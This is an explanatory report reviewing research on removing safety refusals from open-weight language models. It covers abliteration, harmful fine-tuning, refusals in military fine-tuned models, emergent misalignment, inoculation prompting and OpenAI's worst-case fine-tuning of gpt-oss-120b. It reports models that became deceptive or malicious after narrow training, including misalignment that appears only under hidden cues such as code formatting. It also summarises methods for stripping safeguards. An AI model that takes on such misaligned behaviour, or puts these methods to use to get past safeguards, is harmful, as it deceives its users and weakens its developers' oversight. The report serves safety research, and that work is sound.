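Removing refusals is useful to an attacker because the model already has the knowledge, as the FAR.AI tests showed. Arditi and colleagues' experiment also supports this. They edited the models without giving them any harmful answers to learn from, so the harmful content in the replies must have come from what the models already knew. The edit barely changed the largest Llama 3 model's scores, which went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics.

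The exception was a truthfulness test, on which scores fell by one to three and a half percentage points in the largest model of each family. The test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may come from lost refusals rather than lost knowledge.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) write in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that harmful fine-tuning often removes refusals instead of adding new abilities. The attacker can then use what the model already learned in pretraining. This is why some researchers would rather keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

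*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) makes the bolder claim that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour. The researchers saved copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning. They then trained later copies on data from the earlier stage, and earlier copies on data from the later stage. Training a model back towards an earlier stage produced a smaller training error than training it forward in every model and data set they tried.

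*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the argument that the pretraining data vastly outnumber the safety data and so influence the model much more. It also reports that models trained on more safety examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on harmful ones. The experiment with saved copies is good evidence that safety training is easier to undo than to carry out, but weaker evidence that the amount of pretraining data is the cause.

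Retained knowledge also can't explain why refusals disappear so quickly, because a model could retain a lot of knowledge about explosives and still persistently refuse to discuss them.

### Models that reason before they reply

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning can affect whether they refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such open models, generating five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests and five replies from each chain. Replies that followed the same chain were much more consistent than replies that followed different ones, so whether a model would refuse was not fully determined before it began to reason.

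In a small DeepSeek model that had learned by imitating a larger one, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied with a request. On one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 out of 1. Qi and colleagues had found a similar shallowness in replies rather than reasoning. In OpenAI's 20-billion-weight GPT-OSS model, which had learned to reason about written safety rules, the decision formed more gradually. This difference may not come from the training method alone, because the models also differ in size and the researchers chose 32 requests per model for which the reasoning affected compliance.

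Suppressing the refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in models that don't reason first. It also typically lowered the reasoning models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models with poor safety records, an internal signal of refusal dropped sharply just as the reasoning ended. Models with better records, such as Qwen3's reasoning version, showed little or no drop.

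Gradual refusals are not necessarily durable. Microsoft weakened the safeguards of models including the 20-billion-weight GPT-OSS by training each on a single request.

### Whether deeper safety training lasts

If shallow safety training is the problem, training that covers more of the reply should help. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 on replies that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. When the first forty tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the resulting model gave harmful content 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the ordinary version. After harmless fine-tuning on database queries, it gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the ordinary version.

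Deliberate attacks still worked, but less often. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the deepened model gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary one. The researchers could only add their examples to a finished model, and including them from the start might have worked better.

More recent methods have a stronger effect on later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of safety training that, averaged over three models, suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. The models also became more robust to forced openings. Llama 2's results are a reason for caution, because its robustness improved greatly against forced openings but only modestly against harmful fine-tuning.

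Lyu and colleagues doubt that the right goal is depth, meaning how far into a reply safety training reaches. They found that a model can turn to harmful content after a long stretch of refusal, and they propose training it to recover at any point in a reply. The finding that extra safety examples make a model deteriorate faster is also discouraging, although it concerns the amount of safety training, not its depth.

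Safety training can hold up better when later training isn't aimed at removing it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), two base models learned to exploit their rewards in harmful ways, while some safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all. Reward training can only strengthen behaviour a model already produces, and the safety-trained models rarely produced the harmful behaviour. The protection depended on the training task, and an attacker can design a task that rewards compliance with harmful requests, as Microsoft's researchers did.

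Qi and colleagues got the best result in their own experiments by restricting the fine-tuning itself. When they kept the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their original values, harmful training raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%. This limit works only where a company runs the training for its customers.

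## What happens to refusals when a model is trained on military data?

Companies that build AI models for armed forces can fine-tune them on manuals, doctrine and other military documents. In what appears to be the first published test of how this affects refusals, EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for military use, trained an open model on 1.6 million military questions and answers. The new model refused difficult military questions as often as the original, although fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Most of the refusals disappeared only when the company targeted them directly, by abliteration.

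### What the training data contained

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company EdgeRunner AI built the model of that name from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The company wanted a model that soldiers could run on a laptop, because an enemy can cut the connection to a distant data centre and security rules keep classified material off public networks.

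The training data came from military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, another used the summary and a passage to write question-answer pairs, and a third kept, corrected or discarded each pair. The training was meant to add knowledge for work such as battlefield medicine, vehicle maintenance and military planning. The company had not yet tried to reduce refusals, though it was preparing tests to measure them.

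On four private tests of military knowledge, EdgeRunner 20B roughly matched GPT-5, then one of the best models available. The researchers ran each test at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, and the researchers counted the other seven as ties. A tie on a small test is weak evidence that the models are equally good. For example, on 142 questions about cyber operations, EdgeRunner 20B's error rate at medium effort was 39% higher than GPT-5's, and this still counted as a tie.

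The researchers did not publish the original gpt-oss-20b's scores on these military tests, so it is unclear how much the model learned from its training. This matters for refusals because a model that barely changed in training would probably keep them.

### Questions chosen because models refuse them

The company reported on refusals the following year in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). US Army veterans wrote 221 questions for the paper without help from AI, and the questions' main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. Each question had to be realistic, of a common kind, and likely to make a current model refuse. The results therefore do not show how often models refuse military questions in general, many of which are about subjects like personnel rules or aircraft maintenance.

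A program first searched each reply for words that often accompany refusals, including common ones such as "safe" and "legal". If it found none, the reply counted as an answer. A language model then reviewed the remaining replies and distinguished refusals from deflections, in which the tested model changed the subject or offered only generalities, and from replies in which it lacked the necessary information. Blank replies formed a separate category because they probably came from filters outside the tested model.

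The researchers had tried using the judge alone, but violent material sometimes triggered the judge's safety training and made it mark a full answer as a refusal. In the final version, three different judges agreed with one another on 98.6% to 99.4% of replies. They could still make the same mistakes, and the test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

The 31 public models differed widely. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, answered 1.5% of the veterans' questions, while DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, answered 66.7%. Only three models answered more than half. All nine models that answered 5% or less came from OpenAI or Amazon. The version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast that replied at once answered 58.1% of the questions, while the version that reasoned first answered 16.6%. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so the ranking may have changed since.

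FitzGerald and colleagues regard these refusals as failures, because military work is inherently violent and soldiers often need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. That standard is fair for a military tool but less obviously right for a public model, whose developer cannot tell whether a question about such tactics comes from a soldier or from someone planning an attack.

### Refusals before and after military training

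FitzGerald and colleagues also tested three military models, all made by their own company. They used the veterans' questions and two larger sets written by language models, one of 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions and one of 1,047 questions on 62 military topics. The table gives the share of each set that the models answered.

| Model | Veterans' questions | Variations | Questions by topic |
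| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 22.1% | 4.3% |
| EdgeRunner 20B after abliteration | 69.5% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 85.9% | 67.5% |

EdgeRunner 20B answered about seven of the veterans' 221 questions, the same share as the model it came from. The questions by topic show the same pattern, but they are less realistic. Many use invented terms or cannot be answered, such as one about the weaknesses of an electronic warfare system on an unnamed aircraft carrier.

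The 1,500 variations are the best check for a slight loss of safeguards. The original model already answered about a fifth of them, so it was probably close to answering many others, and even a small general weakening should have noticeably raised the share answered. That share rose by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Llama 2, by contrast, lost some of its safeguards after training on the harmless Alpaca collection. The tests differed, but so did the training, in ways that might explain why EdgeRunner 20B kept its refusals. The company made only small changes to the model's weights, because larger ones made it much worse at military questions. It also trained the model on answers without chains of reasoning, which may have preserved the model's habit of reasoning about safety rules before it replies. Finally, it used a different conversation format in training from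 the one in which the model later received questions, which may have further separated what the model learned from its old behaviour.

A simpler explanation is that the data rarely trained the model to stop refusing. Military manuals contain a lot about first aid, engines and supply, and a public model will usually answer questions about those subjects. A model can train on a million such examples without seeing an answer to a question it would have refused. The researchers did not test these explanations separately, so another company could train on military documents and get a different result.

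The finding also comes from only one model family and one kind of military data. Training on real targeting decisions, for example, might affect refusals more than training on questions drawn from manuals, because each training example would show the model doing violent work. Outsiders also cannot easily check the result, because the company keeps the veterans' questions private on national security grounds. US military personnel and civil servants may ask to audit those questions, but the company has made only the questions by topic available to other researchers.

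### What abliteration removed

The company removed the refusals with a free abliteration program, using the program's standard set of harmful and harmless requests, none of them chosen for military work. The share of the veterans' questions that EdgeRunner 20B answered rose by 66.5 percentage points. Its scores on other military tests fell by an average of 2% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 80% into 78.4%.

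The program can edit a model more or less strongly, and the company tested over 20 versions. These five show how the cost grows:

| Veterans' questions answered | Average relative change, military tests | Average relative change, general tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39.2% | −0.1% | −0.9% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

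No version of EdgeRunner 20B answered more than 93.1% of the veterans' questions. The strongest edit, in the last row, damaged the model's abilities most and left it answering fewer questions than several milder edits did.

The damage extended to non-violent subjects. In the version that answered 93.1%, scores fell by 28% on questions about army personnel procedures and by 24% on maintenance of the C-130, a transport aircraft. Those tests have only 76 and 142 questions, and language models helped write them. Scores on combat medicine and cyber operations fell less. The researchers read some of the questions that heavily edited versions had started getting wrong and found no clear pattern. The chains of reasoning were as long as before but contained more mistakes.

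Arditi and colleagues had found almost no loss of knowledge when they abliterated Llama 3, so the loss evidently depends on the model and the method. A publicly available abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%, but its scores on the general tests fell by an average of 12.3%. The version of EdgeRunner 20B that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions scored 13% lower on truthfulness, which had also fallen in the earlier experiment.

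Abliteration also weakened refusals that had nothing to do with the military. The program measured refusals on a separate set of general harmful requests. A barely changed version of the model refused 95% of these, the version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions refused 57%, and the version that answered 93.1% refused 10%. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend removing only the safeguards that obstruct a mission and keeping others, such as those against harassment or impersonation. Abliteration cannot separate the two well because it acts on a signal that many kinds of refusal share.

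EdgeRunner AI calls abliteration a stopgap, and argues that an armed force must redo all of post-training, without the safety data that cause refusals, to get a model that never refuses and performs as well as possible. This is plausible, but the company did not build such a model. It also did not try the more obvious alternative of fine-tuning EdgeRunner 20B on example answers to the questions it refused. Yang and colleagues had removed nearly all refusals from a Llama 2 model that way, with little loss of general ability. EdgeRunner AI sells military models, so it stands to gain if armed forces conclude that they need specially built ones. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat its measurements, though it does not make them wrong.

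### The second model

EdgeRunner Medium answered 63.7% of the veterans' questions without abliteration, which seems to contradict the result for EdgeRunner 20B. EdgeRunner Medium is a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small 3.2, an open model with 24 billion weights from the French company Mistral. If military training removed this model's refusals, the finding about gpt-oss-20b would be an exception.

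The original model alone may explain the 63.7% answer rate. Public models without military training answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of the questions, so 63.7% is within their range. If military training changed Mistral's refusals as little as it changed OpenAI's, Mistral Small 3.2 would have answered about 64% of the questions before that training, more than every public model in the test except DeepSeek R1.

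But no Mistral model was among the 31, so there is no starting figure for comparison. The training may also have weakened the refusals by accident, as harmless data did in Llama 2, or the company may have included examples that taught the model to answer. The paper does not describe the data for this model. Putting the same 221 questions to the unmodified Mistral model would largely show whether the training weakened the refusals, and it would take little work for anyone with access to the questions.

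EdgeRunner Medium came within six percentage points of the abliterated EdgeRunner 20B. If this is because of the model it was trained from, an armed force could avoid many refusals by choosing a different model to train, without abliterating it.

### ChatBIT, Defense Llama and TRACLM

Far less is public about how often military language models other than EdgeRunner's refuse. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a model called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. The same month, the US company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama for national security work. A US project trained a third model, TRACLM, on unclassified military documents and also produced a set of military tests. In their 2025 paper, FitzGerald and colleagues name that project as one of the few of its kind with published findings.

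American and Chinese developers have both adapted language models to military work, in at least two cases using the same company's open weights. The existence of these three models doesn't show how the training affected refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues tested none of them, and knew of no earlier test of how often models refuse military questions. ChatBIT may have become more willing to answer violent requests than the Llama model it came from, or it may only have learned more military vocabulary.

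### Plans for training on classified data

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, may go further than any of these projects. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review cited an unnamed defence official in reporting that the department was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data.

Models from several companies already read classified material, for example to analyse targets in Iran, but reading it does not change their weights. Training on it would store some of its content in the weights, where it could influence any later answer. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, earlier training contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

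The work would take place in data centres approved for classified projects, using a copy of each company's model. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials intended to start by testing how well the models performed when trained on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

If the whole Defense Department used the same model, it might reveal secrets to staff whose clearance is too low to see them. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this concern in the original report, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*.

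This would give the military its own reason to want refusals. A model might have to answer a soldier's question about explosives but refuse to tell the same soldier what an intelligence report contained. Refusals have proved easy to get around even when developers worked hard on them, so they would be a poor way to protect secrets. Training separate models for different clearance levels would be safer, though more expensive.

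It is not publicly known whether the training has begun. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes "military-tuned" models already in use in September but does not explain how they were tuned or on what data. Some of these models are on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. They include ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which were added on 31 August. Both are approved for sensitive but unclassified information, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, so their addition is not evidence of training on classified data.

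The department's classified systems also use commercial models. The department's technology chief told Vincent that by September, about 90% of that work had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other companies after a dispute over contract terms. Changing suppliers could affect refusals more than military training did in EdgeRunner's experiment. Among the public models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6% of the veterans' questions, Grok 4 answered 42.1%, and GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%. The military versions may behave quite differently, because suppliers can adjust refusals for government customers.

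As of early October 2026, there appeared to be no public report that training on classified data had started. The lack of reports is weak evidence that training has not started, since the department would have good reasons to keep it secret.

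## Does training on violence make a model harmful in other ways?

Fine-tuning a model on faulty computer code, or on bad advice about health, money or sport, can make it harmful well beyond that subject, an effect called emergent misalignment. No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model on combat, targeting or violent game data and then tested its behaviour on other subjects. Any answer about violence therefore has to be inferred from these other cases, which suggest that it matters whether the model learns violence as lawful work or as plain harm.

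### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer contained code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash or called for eradicating humanity.

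The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because they drew interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code.

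Other models have often shown less of the effect, or none. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, training on insecure code caused the effect only in versions specialised for programming.

Emergent misalignment is different from losing refusals. In the repeated experiment, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the original model. But it sometimes suggested crimes to users who had asked innocent questions, a problem that a test counting only refusals would miss almost entirely. Someone who wants a violent assistant needs a model that helps with crimes when asked but doesn't suggest them unprompted.

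Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The model still learned to write insecure code, but they found no broad misalignment, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The original examples probably had a broader effect because they implied that the assistant was malicious, since it hid flaws from users who trusted it instead of supplying them on request.

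### Bad advice and villains

Bad advice has a stronger effect than insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder to screen out of training data.

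Turner and colleagues built similar data sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Wang and colleagues report that after such training, a model with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were still coherent. *Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned four models with different pretraining on the same three data sets. Each data set made all four models misaligned, including one whose pretraining had made it behave much better beforehand.

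To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into simpler features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Of the 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. They then strengthened each one in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned models to test whether it caused the behaviour.

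The researchers named the most influential feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text it responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters, and in conversations to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

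In pretraining, a model learns to write many kinds of character, including villains. These results suggest that later training on bad advice can strengthen the villainous characters, because doing so makes that advice more probable. It would also make other harmful behavior more probable. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models and traced them to web documents. The best-matching documents were stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency.

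Reward training can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became more misaligned as training went on. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". A reward is only a score, with no text to copy, so the model must already have been able to produce that persona.

### Reversing the effect

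A small amount of good data seemed to repair the damage. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. With good health advice instead, the figure was 0.5%, though that model was still more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some of the bad behaviour remained slightly above its original level even after more training.

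Two later studies make the repair look less complete. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign it, and further risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They studied only one model, but the result suggests that length or style may account for part of what looks like a change of character.

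Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that misaligned behaviour can remain even when the usual test questions don't reveal it. They trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting models could pass the usual tests, but still gave misaligned answers when asked to format their answers like computer code.

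Mixing good and bad data had a similar result. *Activation Oracles* (2025) made half of each training set ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned. However, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code and found that fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned under ordinary conditions, but 22.3% were misaligned when the instructions asked for a code format. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes and poisoned only the ones with fish. The model behaved well unless the questions mentioned fishing or the sea.

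### Is the cause overtraining?

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results mostly from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, on either insecure or secure code. They did this twice for nearly every model and saved copies during training. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another model scored the results. When one sentence began with a betrayal by a trusted person, the DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

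Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-weight Qwen3, became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both runs. They were two of the largest models. Three others did so in one run. In the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last saved copy before the effect appeared. Stopping there would have avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of the skill in five of the runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

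OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide saved copies of GPT-4o from partway through training, so the researchers made smaller adjustments to its weights instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding skill.

These reductions are large, but "overtraining" is a loose description of the cause, because the models went through the data only once, which is ordinary practice. A copy also counted as safe if the test found no statistically significant difference, which doesn't show that there was none. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow data set and found no strong run that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned in general.

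The case for early stopping is weakest for the data that most resemble violence. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned. The misalignment appeared early, after 39% of the progress on average, and stopping in time always meant losing more than a tenth of the skill. Part of this result comes from the test itself, because several of its categories concern harm and safety, as the medical data do. Even so, a trainer who uses data about injuring people can't count on early stopping.

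The researchers also found that larger models were more vulnerable, but Domingues and colleagues did not. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 data sets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. If a model showed a behaviour at rate *r* before training and *r′* afterwards, its shift was

Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

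so a rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 data sets. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Model | Average shift | Deception | CBRN dangers | Change in refusals (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 | −2.8 |
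| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.024 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.053 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The two newest models, at the bottom, changed least. The researchers suspect that their training method reached less of Qwen3.8's unusual network, though the smaller changes may also be a sign of progress. Ministral also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score. Each model had only one training run per data set, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

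The CBRN column is the most relevant to weapons, and its shifts are the smallest. Emergent misalignment seems to make a model more deceptive much more readily than it makes the model useful to someone building a chemical weapon.

### From bad advice to violence

FitzGerald and colleagues ran the closest experiment with military data, but they measured refusals and ability, not whether a model became malicious on other subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry trying to reduce refusals could accidentally produce a model that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They did not test this, and some evidence from OpenAI counts against it. Wang and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request. It had a few serious faults, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it was not malicious in general. Training it on bad advice then misaligned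 it about as much as the same training misaligned the ordinary version.

Training on violence presented as lawful and limited may not make a model harmful in other ways either. When a soldier asks how to attack a defended building, a correct answer involves violence but helps the soldier. Military data therefore resemble the teaching-purpose control more than the original insecure code, where the assistant harmed the person it was meant to help. If models generalise from the intention an example implies, training on sound answers to lawful military questions should produce a competent military assistant without making it more broadly harmful.

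But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the control's teaching examples, they found significant misalignment on test questions that also mentioned an educational purpose. For a military model, the equivalent cue would be a military setting, where it would be used nearly all the time. Such a model could pass a safety test made up of civilian questions and still behave badly in military use.

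A model trained on violence that is appropriate in one setting could carry it over to a setting where it is not. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes training models on answers that were acceptable in their own context, then testing them where the same behaviour was not. On gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. On physical safety, the increase was also large for Qwen models, but at most 6.3 percentage points for Llama models, which had started with high rates. A military model might similarly treat a civilian's question about a dispute with a neighbour as a tactical problem, which would be dangerous even without malice.

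Training on plainly harmful examples is more likely to make a model harmful in other ways. The bad-advice experiments suggest that a model trained to approve of torture or the killing of prisoners could also become malicious on other subjects. Dialogue from violent games might have a similar effect if it comes from characters who enjoy killing, because the "toxic persona" feature activates on roughly that kind of speech. Training on a record of moves from those games may do no more harm than training on chess moves, because the record contains no such speaker.

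Careless mistakes in training data could also cause misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, though for code it took three-quarters. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data were bad, even though the model's answers to the usual questions didn't yet show a problem. A targeting data set full of mistakes might therefore be riskier than an accurate one about the same strikes.

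All of this is extrapolation, and the effect is hard to predict from the content of the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment just by training models on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. An experiment on violence would be fairly simple. Researchers could train some copies of a model on military tasks presented as lawful, others on the same tasks presented as criminal, and others on non-violent tasks for comparison. They would then ask each copy unrelated questions, with and without military cues.

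### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting deliberately applies the idea behind the teaching-purpose control. The trainer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues tested this by training a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction said that the model always spoke Spanish, the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to make it a general habit.

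To prevent emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This greatly reduced the misalignment caused by three data sets: insecure code, answers that cheat on tasks, and the unpopular tastes. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, which is what a military trainer would want in order to teach tactical skill without cruelty. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour gave no protection.

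However, inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues could bring the misalignment back by telling a model that it wrote secure code, even though it had learned to write insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness with three data sets. Training the model on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning reduced the weakness but did not eliminate it.

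A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructions protect better if they draw out more of the bad behaviour before training. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), many instructions drew out little of it, possibly because the model refused them. Refusals could be a bigger problem with violent data, because safety training targets violent requests directly. A trainer might have to weaken the refusals first to protect the rest of the model's behaviour.

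In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared inoculation with four other methods used during training. They got the best overall results by mixing in ordinary examples, choosing those where aligned and misaligned models differed most in how well they predicted the text. Dubiński and colleagues' recipes suggest that a model trained on military data with such a defense could be checked by repeating the usual questions in a battlefield setting.

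## Does a model without refusals make a usable weapon?

A model without refusals is only as useful for violence as its abilities allow. The best evidence on biological weapons, from 2025, suggests that models of that time gave novices little practical help. A leading open model of 2026 wrote software to guide an attack drone, but the software worked only occasionally, and almost only in the easiest conditions. Many commercial models will mark targets in drone and satellite images without fine-tuning, so there may be little safety training to undo for that task.

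### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, data on harmful subjects and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could fine-tune the model heavily but could not build a similar one from scratch.

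The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without making it worse at general science questions. They then trained one version for biology, using web searches and expert material, and another for hacking, using puzzles that security specialists practise on. They meant this second stage to make the model more capable, which is not a goal of most experiments on harmful fine-tuning.

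The researchers judged the results against the danger level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. They compared their model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

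On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528. Most of the improvement from fine-tuning came from the model no longer refusing and from its web searches. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one scored above the experts' roughly 20%. But it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training on data made for that purpose.

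Fine-tuning for hacking made almost no difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and the extra training raised its scores by an amount that could be due to chance. In simulated attacks on a whole network, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Most failures came from general faults, such as stopping too early or misusing tools, and training on hacking puzzles did not fix them.

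According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. OpenAI went ahead with the release, and Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small.

OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release, so its findings call for some caution. The researchers also acknowledged that their training data were fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try further pretraining on biology data, some of which OpenAI had filtered out of the original training set. A determined state might therefore do better. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so their comparison overstates how much gpt-oss-120b added to the danger and understates the danger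 from open models as a whole.

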